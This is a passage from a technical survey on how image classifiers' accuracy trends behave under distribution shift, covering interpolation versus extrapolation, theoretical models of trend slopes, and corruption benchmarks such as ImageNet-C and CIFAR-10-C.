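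This is compatible with Yousefzadeh's result, because Yousefzadeh measured the raw features and Bonnasse-Gahot measured a compressed version of them. It is also a weak test, because with 50,000 samples in 4 or 8 dimensions, nearly any point that is not extreme will lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they don't. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and found that eight common methods for plotting such data in two dimensions all lost this property. Bonnasse-Gahot also did not try shifted test sets, so we can't tell whether a shift would move pictures out of the compressed hull.

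His other reply is more useful for studying accuracy trends. With the data compressed to 16 dimensions, about half of the test pictures lay inside the hull, so he could check whether being inside predicted a correct answer. Distance to the nearest training picture predicted it much better. The networks were more often wrong on pictures far from any training picture, even inside the hull, and were usually right on nearby pictures outside it. The effect of being inside the hull was not reliable across networks and datasets.

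Yousefzadeh's distances also suggest that test pictures outside the hull are often close to it. The CIFAR-10 test picture farthest from the hull was about 3,500 units away, less than the average distance of 4,838 between two training pictures. He therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, a short way outside the hull, from leaving the scope of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues call for better geometric definitions that match how well models generalise. If proximity to the training data is what matters, there may be no sharp border where an accuracy trend could suddenly flatten.

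### Why training data do not settle the labels outside

In the earlier example, where the training pictures have brightness from 0 to 1, suppose the correct label is A below 0.3 and B above. Two classifiers follow this rule up to 1. Beyond 1, the first still predicts B and the second switches to A. Both have 100% ID accuracy, and no amount of data from the training distribution can distinguish them. On the test set from 0.5 to 1.5, the first scores 100% and the second 50%.

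In Chen and Xia's probabilistic version of this argument, the training distribution determines the probability of each label given an input only inside its support. Outside the support, the labelling rule can change without affecting the training data. If the shifted inputs include such a region, the average of the training rule over the shifted inputs is arbitrary. The same argument applies to learned features, so moving to a feature space removes the problem only if the supports match there.

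This undermines a version of the older distance bounds that also allows the labelling rule to change:

shifted error ≤ ID error + distance between the input distributions + difference between the labelling rules

The last term compares the training rule with the shifted rule, averaged over one of the two sets of inputs. If the supports differ, this term can take arbitrary values, and nobody can estimate it because there are no training labels outside the training support. Chen and Xia instead pair shifted inputs with training inputs by optimal transport, a method that moves one distribution onto the other with little total movement, and compare the labels within each pair. Their measure is well defined even when the supports differ, but it assumes that the model's output and the loss change at a limited rate as their inputs change.

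Assumptions about the correct rule can also make up for missing training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a mathematical study, proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain classes of functions, within limits on how far outside the training region one goes. In one dimension, the error shrinks exponentially inside the region, but only at a slower, algebraic rate under stable extrapolation. Learning outside the support is therefore possible in some cases, but the data alone do not suffice, because the labels there depend on what we assume about the rule.

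An accuracy trend can stay linear outside the support of the training distribution only if the models extrapolate in related ways, which is a property of the models, not of the support.

### New regions and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, split distribution shift into two quantities. They assume that some features of an input determine its label, such as the shape of an animal, while others do not, such as the background. They call the second group z and measure how its distribution changes between training (p) and test data (q):

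- **Diversity shift** = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two datasets.
- **Correlation shift** = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features that occur in both, where the sum runs over the labels y.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as test data from a region of the input space that was absent from training, which is close to the idea of extrapolation. However, the formula also counts regions that only the training data cover. If brightness is the feature z, the test set from 0.25 to 0.75 has a diversity shift of 0.25, even though it lies entirely inside the training support. The test set from 0.5 to 1.5 has a diversity shift of 0.5.

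Under correlation shift, the training and test data cover the same regions, but the proportions of labels within those regions differ. In the version of the NICO photo dataset that Ye and colleagues built, the training set has 30 pictures of animals on snow and 790 of vehicles on snow, while the test set has 90 and 10. Because animals on snow occur in training, this counts as interpolation under a subset definition. Yet a model that uses snow as a sign of a vehicle will do well in training and badly on the test. This challenges the premise that interpolation keeps the trend steep.

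To estimate both quantities, Ye and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. They train a network to tell from an input and its label whether it comes from the training or the test data. The network reduces each input to 8 features, which should capture what differs between the datasets.
2. They estimate the density of each dataset in these features by placing a small normal curve on every sample and adding the curves up.
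3. They draw 10,000 points from the combined density. A point counts towards diversity shift if either density is below 10⁻¹², and towards correlation shift if both are above 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The cutoffs are necessary because normal curves never reach zero, so the estimated supports always cover the whole space. Ye and colleagues set them by trial, and points whose lower density falls between the two cutoffs count towards neither shift. Their estimates include:

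| Test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife, new camera locations) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new hospital) | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The broad division is plausible, since new cameras and new drawing styles score high on diversity shift. The individual numbers are less reliable. Diversity shift cannot exceed 1, but the estimate for Camelyon17 does, and its error bar is very large. On one split of PACS, changing the network that extracts the features raised the estimate from 0.81 to 2.68.

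The correlation shift of 0.49 for ImageNet-V2 is also odd. It is nearly as large as the 0.55 of Colored MNIST, where colours predict the digit in training but mislead at test time, yet this rebuilt test set has one of the tightest accuracy trends known. Some of the 0.49 may be noise, because ImageNet-V2 has only ten pictures per class, which is very few for estimating a density in 8 dimensions.

Ye and colleagues estimate that both kinds of shift are close to zero for ImageNet-A, which places it almost entirely inside the training distribution. Yet it was built to be difficult and is one of the hardest test sets in use. Ye and colleagues caution that the size of either shift does not indicate how difficult a test set is.

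## Mathematical models of how shift size sets the slope

In a mathematical model, we choose the training and test distributions, so we know whether a test set lies inside the training support, which we rarely know for photographs. We can therefore use such models to determine whether leaving the support flattens the accuracy trend under their assumptions. The answer varies between models, mostly because they differ in how they treat inputs that the training data barely cover.

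### The argument for flattening

Suppose that a share s of the shifted inputs lies outside the training support, and that every model has the same accuracy c on them. On the remaining inputs, each model has its ID accuracy a. Then

shifted accuracy = (1 − s) · a + s · c

Only the term containing a differs between models, so the raw slope is 1 − s. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes, models with 80% and 90% ID accuracy score 45% and 50% after the shift, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to five. A model with 100% ID accuracy would score 55%. If all the inputs lay outside the support (s = 1), the line would be horizontal.

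On the probit scale the same trend is a curve, with a slope of 0.29 between 80% and 90% ID accuracy and 0.11 between 90% and 99%. The straight probit trends that Miller and colleagues found are therefore hard to reconcile with a large share of inputs on which all models score the same.

This is only an illustration, and its premises are questionable. Accuracy outside the support need not be constant. If it rises by k points for each point of ID accuracy, the raw slope is (1 − s) + s · k, so the trend does not flatten when k = 1. Accuracy outside the support could also vary between models for no visible reason. If its standard deviation is 20 points and s is 0.5, the average slope stays at 0.5, but the models scatter by about 10 points around the line, which resembles Camelyon17 more than a flat trend.

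Accuracy on the covered inputs may also differ from ID accuracy. The shifted test set may contain a harder mix of familiar pictures, and on CIFAR-10.1 the raw slope was 1.69. If the covered 60% of a test set had that slope and the other 40% contributed nothing, the overall slope would be about 1. Someone who looked only at the slope would conclude that the shift had not flattened the trend.

We also can't infer extrapolation from a flat trend, because the formula holds for any group of inputs on which all models score the same, such as mislabelled pictures, wherever those inputs lie.

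### Signal and noise in Gaussian data

Miller and colleagues analysed a simple task with two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = 1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, equal to y times a fixed vector μ (the signal) plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. If θ is the vector of weights, the prediction is correct when y · θᵀx is positive. This quantity follows a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so

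probit of ID accuracy = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift replaces the signal μ with αμ + βΔ and the noise level σ with γσ. Here α and γ scale the signal and the noise, Δ is a direction drawn at random, and β is the distance the signal moves in that direction. Substituting these into the formula gives

probit of shifted accuracy = (α/γ) · probit of ID accuracy + (β / γσ) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

The slope is therefore α/γ for every linear classifier. The last part, with β, is the classifier's distance from the line. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the line is at most

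(β / γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

If the noise doubles and nothing else changes (γ = 2), the probit slope falls to 0.5, and classifiers with 90% and 95% ID accuracy score about 74% and 79% OOD. With γ = 4, the slope is 0.25 and they score about 63% and 66%. On raw accuracy axes, the slope between these two classifiers is 1 with no shift, 1.1 for γ = 2 and 0.68 for γ = 4, so the line would steepen slightly before it flattened.

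A larger displacement β widens the band around the line but does not change the slope. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and γ = 2, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 74%. If β equals σ, its actual OOD accuracy is within one point of that with 95% probability. If β is ten times σ, the 95% range is 65% to 81%.

Miller and colleagues checked the theorem by simulation in 100,000 dimensions, with α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. Logistic and ridge regression fell on the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are nonlinear and outside the theorem's scope.

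Every shift in this model is strictly interpolation because the distributions are normal, yet the slope can take any positive value. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a shift with γ = 4 is effectively extrapolation, because in many dimensions the shifted inputs lie about four times as far from the centre as the training inputs, and no realistic training set would contain anything like them.

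That reply does not work for a weaker signal. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the slope is again 0.5, but the shifted inputs move towards the boundary between the classes, where training data are plentiful. If the best linear classifier has 95% ID accuracy, the density ratio never exceeds about 2.8, so the shift stays well inside the training distribution.

Most of these shifts are not covariate shifts, because they change the probability of each label given the input. If an input has a 90% probability of belonging to class 1, doubling the noise level lowers this to about 63%. The odds of the two labels depend on the signal divided by the square of the noise level, so they stay the same only if α = γ² and β = 0. The slope α/γ then equals γ.

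| α | γ | Probit slope | Shifted accuracy at 90% ID | Shifted accuracy at 95% ID | Shifted inputs | Label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 74% | 79% | More spread out | Change |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 63% | 66% | Much more spread out | Change |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 74% | 79% | Closer to the class boundary | Change |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 74% | 79% | Closer to the boundary, less spread out | Stay the same |
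| 4 | 2 | 2 | 99.5% | 99.95% | Farther from the boundary, more spread out | Stay the same |

Under pure covariate shift in this model, moving the inputs outwards steepens the line and moving them inwards flattens it, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This happens because distant inputs lie far from the class boundary, and linear classifiers extend that boundary correctly into regions without training data.

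Another limitation of the model is that, without the displacement, every trend passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so shifted accuracy can fall only if the slope does. Real trends can drop without flattening. On CIFAR-10.1, the best classifier and the weakest listed one both lost about 0.45 probit units, which gives a lower line with a slope of 1. Miller and colleagues wanted the simplest setting that produces a line and did not claim to model real images.

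### When the covariance changes shape

So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction. In real images it is not, because some patterns of pixels vary much more than others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how much it varies in each direction, then the probit of a linear classifier's ID accuracy is θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ). Suppose the shift adds further noise of standard deviation τ, equally strong in all directions. Then

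probit of shifted accuracy = probit of ID accuracy / √(1 + τ²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ)

The factor now depends on θ, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have different shifted accuracies. Suppose an input has a strong feature, with a signal of 1.28 and noise of 1, and a faint feature, with a signal of 0.128 and noise of 0.1. A classifier that uses only one of them has 90% ID accuracy, whichever it uses. After we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, the classifier that uses the strong feature scores 87% and the one that uses the faint feature scores 60%, so they no longer fall on one line.

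The linear trend still holds if the added noise has the same covariance as the original noise, up to a constant factor. For example, adding 25% to the variance of each feature brings both classifiers to 87% accuracy. Miller and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that noise with the same covariance as the images gives a tighter trend than equal noise in all directions. They also note that ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes classifiers more robust to equal noise in this model. This makes sense because a classifier needs large weights to use faint features.

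The line can also break if someone chooses Δ with knowledge of the classifiers, because Δ is then no longer close to perpendicular to their weights. ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, is a loosely similar case.

### Regression error under hard and easy shifts

Theory gives a different result for regression, where models predict a number and are scored by squared error. An error trend plots ID error on the horizontal axis and shifted error on the vertical axis. A slope above 1 means that the shift raises error more for weak models than for strong ones.

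*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* assumes normally distributed inputs with mean zero and a correct rule that is linear. The shift is a covariate shift that changes only the covariance of the inputs. Take the directions in which the training inputs vary independently, and let λ be the training variance in one of them and r the variance of the shifted inputs in the same direction. A shift is *hard* if two conditions hold:

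- The ratio r/λ never increases as λ increases, so the shifted inputs have relatively more variance in the directions where the training inputs had little.
- The average of r is at least as large as the average of λ.

An *easy* shift reverses both conditions.

Ordinary linear regression shows why this matters. With n input dimensions, m training examples and label noise of variance v, the expected error is

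shifted error = v · n/(m − n − 1) · average of r/λ

Without a shift, the average of r/λ is 1. So if the models differ only in how much training data they had, their shifted error is a fixed multiple of their ID error, and the slope is the average of r/λ.

Suppose a third of the directions have a training variance of 2 and the rest have 0.5. A hard shift might change these variances to 1/3 and 4/3, which gives a slope of 1.83. An easy shift might change them to 8/3 and 1/6, which gives a slope of 0.67. The average variance is 1 in every case, so the shifts change only how the variance is distributed across directions.

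In this setting, the slope can also become very large when the inputs shift towards directions that the training data barely cover. For example, if one direction in ten has a training variance of 0.01 and a shifted variance of 1, and the others do not change, the slope is 10.9.

The random-feature result extends this to a simple neural network. The first layer has random weights that never change, and training fits only the output layer. The models differ in their number of random features, which is the width of the first layer. If there are more features than training examples and no ridge penalty, shifted error is an exactly linear function of ID error. When the training and shifted inputs have the same average variance, the slope is

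slope = (ω + φ · average of r/(φ + xλ)) / (ω + φ · average of λ/(φ + xλ))

Here φ is the number of input dimensions per training example, ω depends on the network's nonlinearity, and x is a positive number that does not depend on the width. Both averages give the most weight to directions with small λ. A hard shift moves variance into those directions, so the slope is at least 1. For an easy shift, the slope is at most 1. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, defend the assumption of equal average variance by arguing that practitioners routinely standardise their inputs.

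The linear trend depends on having enough features. With fewer features than training examples, the trend curves strongly even without a ridge penalty, because very small models tend towards chance performance, which is about equally bad on both distributions. Adding a ridge penalty to wide networks bends the line only slightly.

Many shifts are neither hard nor easy, because they raise r/λ in some directions and lower it in others without a consistent pattern. One example in the random-feature study compares two shifts over four directions. Only one of the four ratios between them is out of order, yet which shift causes the larger error depends on the network's width and activation function. So even in this simple setting, we can't always rank two shifts by size without specifying the network.

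The study supports its prediction about slopes with ImageNet classifiers. Their accuracy trend has a slope above 1 on greyscale pictures, which are hard, and below 1 on pictures whose labels human annotators agreed on, which are easy. This is weak support because the slopes are for raw accuracy. If a perfect classifier scores 100% on both test sets, a straight trend in raw accuracy must have a slope above 1 when it lies below the diagonal and below 1 when it lies above.

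### Directions missing from the training data

In the random-feature model, the training inputs vary at least a little in every direction. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) allows directions in which the training inputs do not vary at all. If the shifted inputs vary in such a direction, some of them lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is extrapolation in the strict sense.

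They study linear models trained with a ridge penalty, in the limit of many dimensions and many examples. The true weights are random and equally spread over all directions. For regression, their result takes a simple form if the training and shifted inputs have the same total variance, spread evenly over the directions they occupy. If a share s of the shifted directions is missing from training, then

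shifted error = (1 − s) · ID error + s · c

where c is the ID error of a model that always predicts zero. This is the mixture formula again, now as a theorem. A ridge-regularised model gives missing directions a weight of zero, so every model makes the same error there. Extrapolation flattens the trend, and the line stays straight.

In unregularised linear regression, the slope grows without limit as the training variance in a direction shrinks towards zero, because models with little data fit the label noise in that direction and make huge errors. Once the variance is exactly zero, the usual solution gives that direction no weight, so the error there is constant and no longer adds to the slope. The slope depends on whether the models' errors on poorly covered inputs still fall as their ID errors fall.

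For classification, let e be the ID error rate of a model and e′ its shifted error rate. The formula of LeJeune and colleagues can be written as

tan²(πe′) = h · u · tan²(πe) + (u − 1)

Under the same even-spread assumption, u is 1/(1 − s), so it equals 1 when training covered all the directions. The number h measures how the shift interacts with the task, and it exceeds 1 when the shifted inputs vary most in directions that matter little for the label. The two shifts below separate these effects.

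| ID accuracy | Harder shift, all directions covered (h = 5, u = 1) | Half the directions missing (h = 1, u = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| 95% | 89.2% | 74.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

With all directions covered, the raw slope rises from 1.2 to 1.8 as the models improve, and the probit slope between 80% and 95% ID accuracy is about 0.97. When half the directions are missing, the raw slope falls from 0.41 to 0.23, and no model can exceed 75%. Of the mathematical models in this section, this one comes closest to the hypothesis, because interpolation keeps the trend steep on the probit scale and extrapolation flattens it.

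When u = 1, the formula gives a line with a slope of exactly 1 on the scale log tan(πe), which LeJeune and colleagues call strikingly similar to a probit transformation. They suggest that rebuilt test sets may involve no missing directions. The probit slopes near 1 for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are consistent with this but do not prove it.

The result assumes linear models on a fixed set of features. It does not hold for the logistic and hinge losses, which have no consistent relation between the two distributions under the same shifts. If a penalty on the absolute values of the weights replaces the ridge penalty, the result holds only for some shifts.

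LeJeune and colleagues also trained seven deep networks to tell even from odd digits in MNIST and tested them on ARDIS, a harder set of handwritten digits. Each network followed its own curve during training, and the formula fitted all of them well except a ResNet50. The formula has two free parameters per network, so this is a modest test of it. The separate curves do suggest that networks with different learned features may not share a single trend.

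### Steeper in error, flatter in accuracy

The trend flattens as the shift grows in one mathematical model and steepens in another. This is partly because squared error has no upper limit, whereas accuracy cannot fall far below chance. A shift that multiplies the error of all trained models widens the gaps between their errors, but it narrows the gaps between their accuracies once those are close to chance.

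Suppose two regression models predict a number with a variance of 1, their errors are normal and independent of the true value, and we use the sign of each prediction as a class label. Their squared errors are 0.1 and 0.4 before the shift. The shift then multiplies both errors by the same factor, which is the slope of the error trend:

| Slope of the error trend | Accuracy of the better model | Accuracy of the weaker model | Raw slope of the accuracy trend |
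|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 90.3% | 82.1% | 1 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 73.6% | 1.28 |
| 30 | 66.7% | 58.9% | 0.94 |
| 300 | 55.7% | 52.9% | 0.35 |

For the same two models, the error trend becomes 300 times as steep while the accuracy trend steepens a little and then flattens. A steep error trend can therefore accompany a flat accuracy trend, and a study of one can't be shown to contradict a study of the other without a conversion like this one.

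The models still differ in how they treat labels. The random-feature model keeps the labelling rule fixed, while adding noise in the model of Miller and colleagues changes the label probabilities. The studies also vary different things, such as network width, the amount of data or the strength of regularisation. A slope describes a family of models, and a family that improves with width may behave differently on poorly covered inputs from one that improves with more data.

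### Images that separate two models

Mania and Sra make no assumptions about the shape of the data. Their argument starts from which models are right on which images. They call a set of models *ordered* if each model gets right every image that a less accurate model gets right. Real models come close to this. For an ordered pair, the ID accuracies differ only by the images that the better model alone gets right. Let p be the share of such images in the ID test set and q their share in the shifted one. After the shift there may also be a share q′ that the weaker model alone gets right. The slope of the line through the two models is then

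slope = (q − q′) / p

The trend flattens if images that only the better models get right become rarer, or if weaker models start to get some images right that better models get wrong. For example, if one model scores 80% and the other 90%, p is 10%. If only the better model is right on 4% of the shifted test set and only the weaker one on 2%, the slope is (4% − 2%) / 10% = 0.2.

Mania and Sra measure the size of a shift by how much the frequencies of such groups of images change. For every three models there are eight combinations of right and wrong answers. They leave out the two in which all three models agree, because changing how often those occur moves all three points up or down equally. For each remaining combination A, they require

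(1 − δ₁) · P(A) − ν₁ ≤ Q(A) ≤ (1 + δ₂) · P(A) + ν₂

where P(A) and Q(A) are its shares in the ID and shifted test sets. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the requirement holds with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. Apart from the small corrections ν₁ and ν₂, the slope between ordered models must then lie between 0.69 and 1.38. The fitted raw slope of 1.11 is inside that range.

This requirement and the ordering together imply that the models lie near a line, and neither is enough alone. For ordered models, Mania and Sra prove that some line passes within

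(25/64) · (accuracy range) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 · (the larger of ν₁ and ν₂)

of every model. For the ImageNet models, this gives a guarantee of about 11 points. The straight line on raw axes actually misses by at most 4.4 points, so the guarantee is loose even for a mild shift. On CIFAR-10.1 they needed δ₂ = 1.7, which they acknowledge leads to a poor guarantee.

As δ₁ approaches 1, the images that separate the models may vanish from the shifted test set, so a flat line becomes possible. As δ₂ grows, a very steep line also becomes possible. A large shift in this sense can therefore flatten the line but doesn't have to. In one of the paper's examples, three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% score 50%, 90% and 90% after the shift, so the slope is 4 between the weaker two models and 0 between the stronger two.

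Shift size in this account depends on how much the overlap between models' right and wrong answers changes, not on where the inputs lie. A test set completely outside the training support could still be a small shift if the answers overlapped in the same proportions as before, while one inside the support could be a large shift if it contained mostly pictures that some models get right and others get wrong. Mania and Sra say they do not know why models make such similar mistakes, but suggest training data or model classes as possible reasons. If shared training data are the reason, the similarity might well weaken on inputs that those data do not cover. Weaker models would then more often be right where stronger models are wrong, which would both lower the slope and increase the scatter.

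## Corruption severity as a measure of shift size

Testing these mathematical models on real pictures requires a series of test sets that differ only in the size of the shift. Image corruptions come closest to meeting this requirement. A program adds noise, blur or fog to an ordinary test picture, and a setting controls how much. A foggy picture of a frog still shows a frog, so researchers can score any classifier on the corrupted pictures without relabelling them.

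### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard collection, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation pictures:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
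| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption type comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich added four more types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) that researchers may use to tune their methods, and made smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C.

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the strength of each level by hand, separately for each type of corruption. Impulse noise, for example, turns scattered pixels into bright or dark specks, and a higher level means more specks. In a CIFAR-10 picture of 1,024 pixels, going from specks on 1% of the pixels to specks on half of them would raise the number of changed pixels from about 10 to 512. Hendrycks and Dietterich show a frog at all five levels and describe the range as "from negligible to pulverizing".

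A severity level does not isolate a single change perfectly. Each foggy image has a different fog pattern, because real fog varies. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise has slight compression damage too.

### Why levels have no common unit

Severity levels order the versions of one corruption, but level 3 of blur and level 3 of noise are not shifts of equal size, and which is larger depends on the picture. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. This changes nothing on a patch of even blue sky, but it erases a pattern of pixels that alternate between 0 and 1, because averaging neighbouring pairs turns every pixel into 0.5. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes each pixel by about 0.1 in both the sky and the pattern, and the pattern stays easy to see.

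Hendrycks and Dietterich recognised that corruptions differ in difficulty, and noted that fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. They correct for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five levels)

This is a sensible way to average scores over corruptions, but a poor measure of shift size here. If we call a shift large when models make many errors on it, the largest shifts are by definition those where accuracy is close to chance. Raw slopes are usually small there whatever the cause, so part of the hypothesis would be true by construction.

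ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built alongside ImageNet-C, has a finer scale. Its sequences have more than 30 frames, and in many of them a picture gradually brightens, tilts or changes size. They score networks by how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next, so ImageNet-P yields no accuracy trend. They also kept the steps small enough that the pictures stay close to the originals. Even so, a ResNet-18's prediction changed in 15.6% of neighbouring frame pairs when the picture changed size.

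A continuous measure could instead use the images alone, for example the typical change per pixel, which would put blur and noise on one axis. However, an experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that this measure would miss something important.

### Different trends at similar magnitude

Miller and colleagues tested a set of CIFAR-10 models on pictures with two kinds of added noise. One was isotropic Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently and looks like static. The other had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so this noise forms smooth patches. The two kinds of noise had similar magnitude, but R² was 0.44 for the isotropic noise and 0.93 for the matched noise. This fits the theory of the previous section, in which a trend stays straight if the shift scales the covariance without changing its shape.

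The experiment matters because it holds shift size roughly constant. The two shifts would have about the same size on a scale based on change per pixel, and clean training pictures contain neither kind of noise. Yet the accuracy trend is tight for one and loose for the other. These R² values do not show whether the slopes also differed.

The type of corruption made a difference across the rest of CIFAR-10-C as well:

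| Corruption | R² (probit scale) |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Brightness | 0.940 |
| Noise with the covariance of CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.93 |
| Isotropic Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Eight corruptions gave clean linear trends, with an R² of about 0.94 or more: fog, brightness, snow, defocus blur, spatter, elastic distortion, frost and saturation. None of these is a noise corruption. For several of the others, Miller and colleagues found no linear trend.

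Ordinary photographs include foggy, dark and slightly out-of-focus scenes but rarely contain static, so a supporter of the hypothesis could class corruptions that resemble those scenes as interpolation and noise as extrapolation. The results lean that way, but matched noise and elastic distortion are exceptions. Both gave fairly tight lines, although ordinary photographs contain neither.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet and found that many corruptions gave straighter lines on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. They did not explain why. One possible reason is that the ImageNet models cover a wider range of ID accuracies, which tends to raise R². Another is image size, since a network can average pixel noise over more pixels in a larger image. Either way, a corruption's name and severity level do not determine how well a line fits.

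### Slopes on corrupted pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores allow a rough estimate of the slope for two corruptions. The clean errors in this table are also relative to AlexNet, whose clean error rate is 43.5%.

| Network | Clean error | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Frosted glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 71 | 75 | 97 | 99 |
| ResNet-18 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 91 |
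| VGG-19 | 63 | 68 | 89 | 98 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 57 | 80 | 89 |

The error rate on brightness-corrupted images falls almost in proportion to the error rate on clean images. With frosted glass blur, the error rate hardly falls at all between AlexNet and VGG-19, although VGG-19's error rate on clean images is 16 percentage points lower.

This lets us bound the raw slope between AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose clean accuracies differ by 19.6 points. AlexNet's error rate on glass blur cannot exceed 100%, so an 11% reduction is at most about 11 points, and the slope is at most about 0.6. AlexNet's error rate on brightness is presumably no lower than on clean images, so a 43% reduction is at least about 19 points, and the slope is at least about 0.9. The slope therefore depends on the type of corruption, at least for these two networks and with the five levels averaged.

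The average over all 15 types hides this difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative score, which compares the accuracy each model loses to corruption with the accuracy AlexNet loses. A score of 100% means that both lose the same number of points, which corresponds to a raw slope of 1 between them. ResNet-50 scores 105%, so its average slope is a little below 1. They conclude that newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mostly because they were more accurate in general. Architecture still made some difference, since DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error rate than ResNet-50 (25.6% vs. 23.9%) but a lower average corruption error (73.4% vs. 76.7%).

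Averaging over levels could hide even more. If the raw slopes at the five levels were 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, a plot of average accuracy would have a slope of 0.78. A reader would see slight flattening and miss the sharp drop in slope at the top levels, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* reports fitted slopes for two corruptions. The study examined how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. When accuracy on shifted pictures is linear in accuracy on ID pictures, agreement usually is too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For fog, the slope was 0.834 for accuracy and 0.870 for agreement; for snow, the slopes were 0.762 and 0.766. The study also fits lines to the two rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, so we can compare them with the corruptions. The last two columns follow from the fitted lines.

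| Shifted test set | Probit slope | Intercept | R² | Shifted accuracy at 80% ID | Shifted accuracy at 95% ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 68.9% | 87.9% |
| Fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 68.2% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 64.0% | 83.6% |
| Snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 63.8% | 83.3% |

The trend line for artificial fog is almost the same as the line for one rebuilt test set, and the line for artificial snow is almost the same as the line for the other. To a person, fog and snow look like much larger changes than a new batch of similar photographs, so how different the images look is not a reliable guide to the slope. The slope for CIFAR-10.1 is lower than the 1.00 from the rough fit to seven of the models in Recht and colleagues' study, probably because the larger collection of models covers a wider range of accuracies.

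The obvious way to test the hypothesis is to fit a separate line at each of the five levels of each corruption. The main results of Miller and colleagues and of *Agreement-on-the-Line* do not include the slopes of such lines. The work required can't be the obstacle, because corrupted pictures keep their labels and the models already exist. *Agreement-on-the-Line* came close, since it estimated the accuracy of one ResNet-18 on every corruption at every level. Its method fits an agreement line for each shifted set before making an estimate, so the computation presumably produced a slope for every level. The published result is how closely the estimated accuracies match the true ones, with an R² of 0.974. CNS-Bench tested models at several strengths and found that their ranking changed, but we can't infer the slope from a change in ranking.

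### Restoring the line at test time

Adapting networks to corrupted pictures can turn a loose accuracy trend into a tight one. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied methods that adjust a trained network while it classifies the shifted pictures, using the pictures but not their labels. The simplest, BN_Adapt, changes batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales signals by a mean and a variance stored during training. BN_Adapt recomputes both from the shifted pictures. TENT also tunes the rescaling so that the network's predictions become more confident.

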